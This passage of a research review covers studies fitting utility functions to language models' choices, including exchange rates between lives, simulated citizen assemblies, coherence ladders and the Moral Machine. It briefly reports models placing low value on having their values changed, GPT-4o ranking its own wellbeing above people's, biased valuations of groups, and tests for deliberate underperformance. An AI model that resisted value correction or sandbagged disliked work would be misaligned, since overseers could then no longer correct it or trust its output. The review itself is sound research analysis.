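The researchers also tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on altered versions of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels, and put them after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. These models were therefore much less sensitive to such changes than GPT-3.5 was to restated prices in the budget experiment.

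### No people answered the questions

Mazeika and colleagues used no human subjects, according to their NeurIPS checklist. Their study shows that models' preferences are regular, but it doesn't show that they are more regular than people's. The models' preferences were more regular than a random answerer's, but most people's presumably would be too on a list that includes both $10 and $500,000.

Comparing people and models directly would require a shorter list of outcomes. GPT-4o gave 179,300 answers, 20 for each of 8,965 pairs, and a person who took five seconds over each answer would need almost 250 hours. Splitting the questions among many people wouldn't work, because pooling their choices would create contradictions, as it did in the budget experiment. Each person would have to answer enough questions to fit their own utility function, perhaps about a few dozen outcomes, and the models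 would have to answer the same questions.

### Gambles, delays and internal activations

A model can have transitive preferences between guaranteed outcomes without having sensible preferences between risky ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. If the fitted utilities are −1 for $0 and 0.2 for $100, the gamble should have a utility of −0.4 under expected utility theory. The average difference between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.874.

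The errors also shrank when the question did not state the probabilities. In capable models, for example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility over the possible candidates.

The method does not guarantee these results. It derives the distances between fitted utilities from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and a model could value gambles on a quite different scale. But a model that placed every 50–50 gamble midway between its two prizes would pass the test without calculating anything.

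The researchers also had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls quickly over the first months and more slowly later. People tend to discount the future this way too. The study makes few comparisons with people, and this one relies on earlier research rather than on people's answers to the same questions. The analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend it found applies only to the others.

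The researchers also trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict an outcome's utility while the model read that outcome alone. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices with close to chance accuracy. In the largest, with 70 billion, it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So before the largest model sees the alternative, its activations already contain information about how it will rank an outcome. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information when it chooses.

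Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Later researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether such utilities predict behaviour.

### What the models preferred

More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. The researchers suspect this is because their training text overlaps. A researcher who adds a second large model to make a simulated sample more varied may therefore get much the same preferences from both.

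To study models' political preferences, Mazeika and colleagues used 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and typical party members. They then plotted the models and these simulated people along axes that follow the largest differences in the answers. The main axis ran from the political left to the right and accounted for 74% of the variation. Most models were close together, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left.

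The politicians on this map are a silicon sample. The correlation between the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Nobody checked the simulated answers against the real politicians' preferences over the same proposals. If Llama exaggerates the differences between parties, the models' positions relative to the politicians will also be wrong. The clustering of the models is firmer evidence, because it comes from their own answers.

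Some outcomes concerned the model itself. More capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. More capable models also gave lower utilities to outcomes in which they would gain power through force.

### Exchange rates between lives

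The most widely discussed results are about how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. For these, the researchers used outcomes that differ in both the group and the number of people, such as saving 10 or 100 terminally ill patients from a given country. They first fitted a utility to each outcome as before. Then they drew a curve for each group X through its utilities at different numbers N:

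U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here b_X is the utility of saving one person from the group, and a_X is how quickly utility rises with the number saved. With a logarithm, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two groups' curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, then one person from group Y is equal to

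e^((b_Y − b_X)/a)

people from group X.

For example, suppose saving one person from Y has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one person from X. If the slope is 1, the exchange rate is e^0.5, or about 1.6. If the slope is 0.2, the rate is e^2.5, or about 12, even though the 0.5 difference hasn't changed. With this lower slope, saving ten times as many people adds only 0.46 to the utility. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to how many people are saved.

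In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Nigerian lives ranked highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American ones. One atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christians' lives. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

A similar analysis used quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk or Vladimir Putin. The paper calls GPT-4o selfish. But the outcome about GPT-4o's own wellbeing referred to it only as "you", which the model may not have taken to mean itself. When an independent critic tried a smaller version on GPT-4o mini, the model valued life years for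 "you" much less if a note said that this meant an AI assistant.

### What an exchange rate says about a real decision

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researcher Olli Järviniemi objected that this description suggests much more than they measured. A reader might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing Americans in a military crisis, to give Japanese lives ten times the weight when comparing charities, or to tolerate ten times as many deaths among American employees as among Japanese employees if it ran a company. An experimenter could test these expectations by putting the model in each situation and varying the nationalities. The study instead fitted curves to answers about abstract pairs of outcomes, and Järviniemi thought this was very little evidence about any of the three cases.

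Mazeika replied that the questions were less abstract than Järviniemi had implied, because they concerned patients who would otherwise die. He added that several phrasings gave very similar results and that the logarithmic curves fitted well. He answered a related criticism by saying that preferences about hypothetical cases matter in their own right. He argued that most people would worry if someone said they hated people from some country, even without proof that the speaker would hurt anyone.

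His comparison supports paying attention to the ranking, but it doesn't justify the number. An experiment by the critic who had tested "you" casts more direct doubt on the number. The original question mentions only the people saved under each option, so a model could take it as a choice between two pieces of good news. The critic reran the analysis with the released code, but included in each option both who is saved and who dies.

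| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated as well |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the inequality disappeared. The paper's own checks on wording might not have revealed this, because they used correlations between whole sets of utilities, which can stay high even when the gaps between a few similar outcomes change a lot.

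Mazeika answered that the new wording describes different states of the world, so he would not expect identical utilities. He had meant the original questions to be about news relative to an assumed starting point. He also agreed that models don't have a single utility function, and said that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. But if the original question was about news, its answers don't measure how many lives the model would give up for one other life. The reworded question is closer to such a trade, and it produced much smaller rates. GPT-4o seemed to favour some groups in these questions, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed rate of ten to one.

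### Retraining on simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with more representative ones. They took the idea from citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot discuss a public question and try to agree. They simulated an assembly by prompting Llama 3.3 70B to answer as different people. These people's profiles came from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large government survey, and gave details such as age, occupation, income and state.

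Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 pairs of outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If four of the six citizens chose A, the target probability for A was 67%. The training also penalised changes to the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities.

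On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On the political map, it moved away from the cluster of other models. It named its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. The test questions seem to be new pairings of the 373 outcomes used in training, so they don't test agreement on new outcomes.

The experiment shows that training can change a model's choices to match a chosen target, but it doesn't show that the target resembles the American public. Each citizen's other details came from survey records, but the researchers assigned party at random, half Democrat and half Republican. The random assignment removes the real link between party and traits such as ethnicity, and the even split leaves out independents. The prompt also included instructions for Democrats not to assume far-left views and for Republicans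 not to assume moderate ones. Those instructions push the assembly to the right, so they may account for some of the change the paper describes as a reduction in political bias.

The paper's limitations section says that models stood in for human participants and calls the experiment a proof of concept. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* omits this and describes the assembly as a representative group of individuals, so a reader could easily conclude that real citizens had voted. If the model simulating the citizens is biased, the retrained model will learn that bias as if it were public opinion.

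### Later runs of the method

The figures above come from models released in 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar analysis to some later models. Of these, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast was close to valuing lives equally across both race and sex. So GPT-4o was not the only model with unequal rates, although what such rates mean is as uncertain in this analysis as in the original.

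Several papers from 2026 modify the fitting method in ways that address some of its weaknesses. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers only 144 scenarios, few enough to ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each, so its results don't depend on which pairs an algorithm selects.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes lives saved, grouped by religion, country and animal species. It adds a check on whether saving more members of a group has a higher fitted utility, which the original fit doesn't require. In the independent rerun of the exchange-rate analysis, the fit sometimes gave $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000, which the critic attributed to noise in the estimates. Such errors can distort the curves used to calculate exchange rates.

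*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a paper on transferring beliefs between versions of a model, uses a different list of 500 items and 12,500 comparisons. It gives every item the same variance, so the fit adjusts only the means. It also measures decisiveness separately from cycles, which helps when comparing two versions of a model because training could make choices firmer without removing the contradictions between them.

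## Whether fitted preferences predict new choices and behaviour

Fitting a utility function to a set of choices is easy. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its choices contain no cycles, and a fitted utility function would predict its choice in every pair left out of the fit. But the ranking would depend only on how the outcomes are worded, so rewording them could change it.

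Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that one can always fit a utility function to pairwise choices. They argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices left out of their fit, but those choices were between outcomes from the same list. Later researchers have changed the outcomes, asked about them in a different form, or given the model a task in which its preferences might affect its behaviour.

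### Improving an outcome step by step

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved A to B. If they don't, their preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 outcomes from the Mazeika list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, and people revised some of them. The versions differed in quality but not in quantity, so a generator might go from poor to excellent, but the number of generators stayed the same. The researchers call each set of seven versions, including the original, a ladder. They compared every version with the same 30 statements on other subjects and asked about each pair 20 times, as Mazeika and colleagues had.

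Each ladder and statement together produce seven win rates, where the win rate is the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder's version over the fixed statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

In the researchers' example of a failing curve, the win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. The model chooses the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better. If the fifth rate were 0.65, the curve would pass. Falls in the experiment were usually larger than this fall of 0.02, because one answer out of 20 changes a win rate by 0.05.

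When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But only 59.5% of their curves passed on average across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Many models recognised an improvement when they saw both versions, but were sometimes less likely to choose the improved version over something else.

The 10.1% score is from GLM-4.5 Base and is hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues say that the model's win rates had a strong trend in the wrong direction, but their own test found a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its curves. Without this model, the average is 62.8% and the lowest score is 25.3%.

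The researchers ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. The middle model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning. These results don't fit the earlier finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small models' values more coherent, but they did not test this.

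Reasoning also helped much less outside the GPT-5.4 family. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 76.0% to 80.1% and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Would people pass?

The test is stricter than transitivity. A curve that falls from 90% to 80% fails, even though the model usually prefers both versions to the fixed statement. A fall can produce a cycle in the model's usual choices only if the win rate drops from above 50% to below it.

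Noise can also make a coherent agent fail. Suppose an agent would choose one version 50% of the time and the next, better version 55% of the time. With 20 independent answers for each, the better version would have the lower observed win rate about 32% of the time. A curve has six pairs of neighbouring versions, and this can happen in any of them.

Chance probably explains fewer of the models' failures than this calculation suggests. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. The models could also usually tell the versions apart. Even if every mistake in the direct comparisons involved neighbouring versions, the models ordered about 90% of neighbours correctly. It is less certain that each step changed only the intended feature. When GPT-5.5 checked the ladders for this, at most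 9 of the final 100 passed cleanly, and the result for the others was inconclusive.

A decisive model, however, can pass without responding to the improvements. If it rejects all seven versions every time, its curve stays at zero and never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had an upward trend in 86.1% of its curves but passed on only 25.3%. The ranking of models therefore partly reflects decisiveness. A flat curve provides no evidence that the model's preferences extend to the new versions, though it isn't necessarily a mistake, since even an excellent generator may be worth less than saving many lives.

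Ajayi and colleagues also used a more lenient test. They fitted the probability of choosing version t over statement c with

P(choose t over c) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

where σ converts any number into a probability, β is the effect of moving up one step, and γ_c allows for some statements being harder to beat than others. They fitted this to 80% of the pairs and predicted the rest. If we take one answer in which the model chose the ladder's version and another in which it didn't, the fit gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, this dropped to 66.4%. So the models did respond to the improvements, though not always step by step.

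Nobody has given these ladders to people. One ladder takes 4,200 answers, or almost six hours at five seconds each. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that people's choices sometimes form cycles, mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that large violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. People would therefore probably fail on many curves with small steps. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent agent to pass on nearly 100% of curves, which is a reasonable definition of perfect coherence but a poor estimate of how a person would do.

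### Two ways of asking for a price

Ford and colleagues changed the form of the question instead of the outcome. They gave a model a short description of someone's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Because the model was judging on another person's behalf, this study is closer to simulation than the ladder experiment was.

One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other listed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to value the two offers equally. The researchers assumed that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, so the two kinds of answer should agree.

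Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another. If the flights cost $300 and $350, the traveller gains $100 from the first and $150 from the second, so the second should remain the better offer until its price rises by $50. If the model instead estimates that the second flight's price must fall by $20 to make the offers equally good, the two methods give results that differ by $70 and rank the flights differently.

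The study covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 15 answers to each of 300 questions. The questions formed nine sets, each with one type of item and one description of a person. Ford and colleagues looked for the item values that best matched the average answers, without restricting what those values could be. For five of the models, no single utility function could reproduce the answers in any of the nine sets. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four sets.

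With the best possible values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions involved only three rooms and had a different structure, so the larger errors don't show that models understand hotels less well. Qwen had the largest error for hotels even though it failed in the fewest sets. Its answers may have varied more, which would make a real inconsistency harder to detect.

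Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons. The preferred offer clearly reversed in only 2.1% to 12.5%. The models were therefore much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was. A researcher using simulated customers to rank two products might not notice the problem, but one using them to set a price could get a different price by changing the kind of question.

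People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how the question is framed. Ford and colleagues say the important question is whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, but they can't answer it because their study had no human participants. The 2023 budget experiment did include people, and restating the prices lowered GPT-3.5's consistency far more than theirs. However, GPT-3.5 is much older than the models Ford and colleagues tested.

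### Decisions under uncertainty

A doctor's decision depends on how likely an illness is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors in language models' decisions about four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

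The researchers then estimated the penalties for each outcome that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. The choice with the lowest expected penalty is to rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who knows a model's probabilities can therefore infer the relative penalties from its decisions.

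The table gives the share of decisions that had the lowest expected cost, given the model's probabilities and one of two sets of costs. For the last column, the prompt also stated the true probability of illness, and the researchers re-estimated the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from decisions | Estimated costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
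| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models' reported costs explained their decisions poorly. The estimated costs explained the decisions better, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some problems, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains.

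In the more informative test, Yamin and colleagues told models to use specified costs and predicted from earlier estimates how much this instruction would improve the models' decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 with costs estimated after the instruction, but those estimates were based on the same decisions they were used to explain. The instruction usually moved the models' implied costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

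A similar prediction failed when the researchers supplied the true probability of illness instead. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones. Given a probability, models made more definite diagnoses, as if they had become less willing to defer. The information should have changed only the models' beliefs, but it also changed their apparent preferences. Simulations of people have the same problem, because adding a fact to the prompt may also change what the simulated person seems to want.

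### Principles, choices and games

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares language models' stated preferences (the general principles they endorse) with the preferences revealed by their choices in detailed scenarios. Researchers define these terms differently, though. Some call a model's answer to "Which outcome would you prefer?" a revealed preference because it is a choice between two options, while others call it stated because it is a report about a hypothetical case.

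The scenarios can also create a gap between stated and revealed preferences. The blogger Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to two kinds of scenario used by Gu and colleagues. In some, they told the model it was a person with a given appearance and income, so its answers may reflect that character. In others, they made it choose a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer and treated the choice as gender bias. The model has to pick some pronoun, so a single answer is weak evidence of bias.

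*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard one-shot questions and then from their choices in strategic games. Models appeared to give more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing the games. For every model, the apparent weight on the environment was large in the questions and substantially smaller in the games. In both settings, the models seemed to give little weight to the gap between their own payoff and their partner's.

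Experiments have found that people's answers to these one-shot questions are related to their behaviour in games. Researchers can't assume the same is true of a model just because its answers look human.

### Advice, refusals and effort

A model might work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving people or animals. These utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 94.4%. As the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes, the rankings were mostly unsurprising, with elephants above cockroaches, for example. But they also showed the same unequal values for people of different nationalities and religions that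 earlier work had found.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

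| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A direct plea for effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, and the preferred outcome had no reliable effect for any model on any task. A plea for effort did improve the models' work, so they were capable of doing better. Zhou and Ackerman also found no sign that larger utility differences had more effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

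Models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so the consequences in the prompt could affect the writing. They chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, whereas most of the less preferred rewards were still good, such as saving fewer people. The experiment shows that models didn't write better for rewards that ranked higher in their fitted preferences, but it doesn't show that they ignore every outcome they would reject.

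A lack of extra effort also doesn't prove that a model has no preference. A conscientious human translator might prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The evidence against a preference would be stronger if the model's fitted preferences didn't even affect which charity it recommended.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured five leading models' preferences between various entities by two methods, which gave highly consistent results. The models then advised simulated users on donations, without being told to act on their preferences. All five gave advice that matched their preferences, and all five refused more often when asked to recommend donations to an entity they liked less.

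The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to perform a task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the work was connected with an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no difference. On complex tasks that required a series of actions, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance. They wanted to know whether a model might deliberately do poor work for a cause it disliked, and these results give little evidence that it would.

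The two studies are compatible. Recommending a donation means judging the entity itself, much as the original preference questions did, while an essay can be good or bad whatever its prize money pays for. The donation result may matter more for simulation, because if a researcher uses a model to represent donors without instructing it firmly enough about their tastes, the model's own preferences could determine which causes appear popular.

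### What it takes to have a preference

On a minimal view, an agent prefers A to B if it reliably chooses A when offered both. Most of the models in these studies have preferences in that sense, but so does the model that chooses by alphabetical order. A more demanding view also requires the preference to fit the agent's other behaviour. An agent that wants A should still choose it after A is improved, put a stable price on it, and recommend it when asked for advice.

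Ajayi and colleagues describe current models as having regularity inherited from their training text, not coherent values, and they would be sceptical of claims about emergent values until models pass nearly all of their curves. The obvious reply is that models' choices still show some regularity. Improving an outcome usually made models more likely to choose it, and estimated costs gave some indication of how much telling a model to use different costs would improve its decisions. People also give inconsistent prices, and we don't conclude that they have no preferences.

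This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that models' choices are arbitrary. It is less helpful for predicting what a model will do next, because models' choices are more regular on some tasks than on others. A general coherence score would hide that difference. For example, the same kind of fitted ranking can predict which donation a model recommends but be useless for predicting the quality of an essay it writes.

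People's survey answers are useful to social scientists partly because researchers have spent decades checking how those answers relate to what people buy, how they vote and how they treat others. Those checks don't cover simulated respondents. If a simulated respondent's choices between pairs of products match people's, the researcher still has to find out whether the prices it says it would pay match too.

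## Moral trade-offs answered by models and by people

Many of the experiments on fitted preferences had no human participants, but researchers have often given the same moral dilemmas to both people and models. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether models are more extreme than people. However, most of them compare averages, and a model's average can be extreme for reasons that have little to do with its values.

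### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or it can swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people made 39.61 million such choices.

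The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the two groups: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the car has to swerve, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal.

The effect of an attribute, technically called the average marginal component effect, is the average change in the chance of being spared when only that attribute changes. Among people, the effect of age was 0.49 in favour of the young. When a younger group faces an older one, exactly one of them survives, so people spared the young in 74.5% of cases and the old in 25.5%, a difference of 49 percentage points. A model that spared the young in 90% of cases would have an effect of 0.80.

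The human figures are worldwide averages, and countries differ. Of the 130 countries, people in Japan had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group, with an effect of 0.374, but they still spared it in about 69% of cases.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave written versions of the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model. GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but it more strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and people obeying the law over those breaking it. Takemoto suggested that models make more uncompromising decisions than people, perhaps because their training rewards confident predictions.

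PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving smaller groups, but when Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, its explanation was often that fewer people would die. It seems to have misread the dilemmas, so the group-size result is weak evidence of what it valued.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives approximate effects for two families of OpenAI models. A negative number means a preference for the opposite group.

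| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe a model's preference as possibly overemphasised if it is in the same direction as people's but stronger by more than about 0.3. They give examples but no total for the 468 effects (nine attributes for each of 52 models). Three of GPT-4o's effects exceed people's by about 0.3 or more, as do three to five of GPT-4's, depending on how the human figures are rounded.

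Some of the models' preferences were weaker than people's or opposite to them. GPT-4o's preference for the young was 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people. Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models favoured passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, whereas people had the opposite preference in each case.

To summarise each model, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the distance between its nine effects and people's, with zero meaning a perfect match. Among open-source models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, the distance for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 in version 3 and 1.6 in version 3.1. This measure can't show which models are extreme, because a preference that is 0.3 too strong adds as much distance as one that is 0.3 too weak.

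### A stronger preference or less noise

A large effect can mean that a respondent gives an attribute more weight relative to other considerations, or gives it the same weight but chooses with less noise. As in Thurstone's random utility model, a single effect can't distinguish the two. Comparing several effects can help, because lower noise should strengthen all of them.

People's effect of 0.6 for humans over pets means they spared the humans about 80% of the time, while GPT-4 spared them more than 95% of the time. Halving the noise in Thurstone's formula, with the weight unchanged, raises 80% to about 95%, so GPT-4 did not necessarily give human lives more weight than people did.

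Halving the noise has much less effect on a preference that starts close to 50%. People spared women in about 55% of cases, and the formula raises this to only 60%, an effect of 0.2. People favoured pedestrians just as mildly, but GPT-4's effect was 0.4 for women and 0.5 for pedestrians, both too large for halved noise to explain. Lower noise also can't explain why GPT-4o favoured the young less than people did, since it would strengthen that preference.

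This calculation is rough. The 80% comes from a crowd, so the formula counts disagreement between people as noise, even though each person may be quite certain. The calculation also assumes that the models' effects measure their response to the dilemma, which is doubtful.

### Labels that look like preferences

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* replicated part of Takemoto's study and found a flaw in its design. Each dilemma labelled its outcomes Case 1 and Case 2, but the attributes were unevenly distributed between the labels. Choosing Case 1 would spare the larger group about 75% of the time, and the same was true of pets over humans and men over women. A model that always answered "Case 1", whatever the dilemma, would therefore appear to have preferences of about 0.5 on all three attributes. For passengers and pedestrians the imbalance was complete, with one label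 always sparing the passengers and the other always sparing the pedestrians.

When the replicators balanced the dilemmas and retested several models, the preferences of GPT-4 and other large models differed substantially from Takemoto's results on many attributes. GPT-4 answered "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" only 33% of the time. In the original design, a bias of that size toward "Case 2" could have added roughly 0.15 to its apparent preference for women and 0.3 to its apparent preference for pedestrians. That would account for most of what lower noise does not explain.

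Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their dilemmas by the earlier method, so their follow-up probably has the same flaw. In their results, an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers with an effect of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. Google may have changed the model's values that much between versions, but the model could also have produced this result by switching which label it favoured.

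The replicators also reworded the instructions, swapped the order, or replaced the labels with (A) and (B) to test whether open-source models still gave the same answers. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of these models, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of dilemmas. For each attribute, the researchers then took dilemmas that differed only in that attribute and compared the answers in three formats at a time.

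| Only difference between the groups | Dilemmas where Llama 3.1 70B's answers did not all agree |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Larger or smaller group | 22% |
| Higher or lower status | 45% |
| Fit or unfit | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Women or men | 70% |

Three coin tosses would give mixed results 75% of the time, so Llama's answers were fairly consistent about humans and group size but close to random about sex. Llama could do the task. With the options labelled Case 1 and Case 2, it chose correctly more than 99% of the time when one option killed people and the other spared them.

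Llama's preferences for saving humans and larger groups mostly survived a change of format, but many of its other apparent preferences did not. Researchers who repeat an identical question would miss this problem, because a model that tends to choose one label will look very consistent. The replicators conclude that current models lack the capacity for complex moral reasoning, but their evidence supports a narrower claim about the models they tested, all of which are now old.

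### Doing nothing and saying no

The wording of a question can produce a similar false preference. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas between a moral rule and the benefits of breaking it, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more than people. A preference for inaction, even when acting would do more good, is called omission bias.

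In their second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias in models. Most models also tended to answer "no", though people did not. A model with this tendency can give different advice depending on whether it is asked about acting or refraining.

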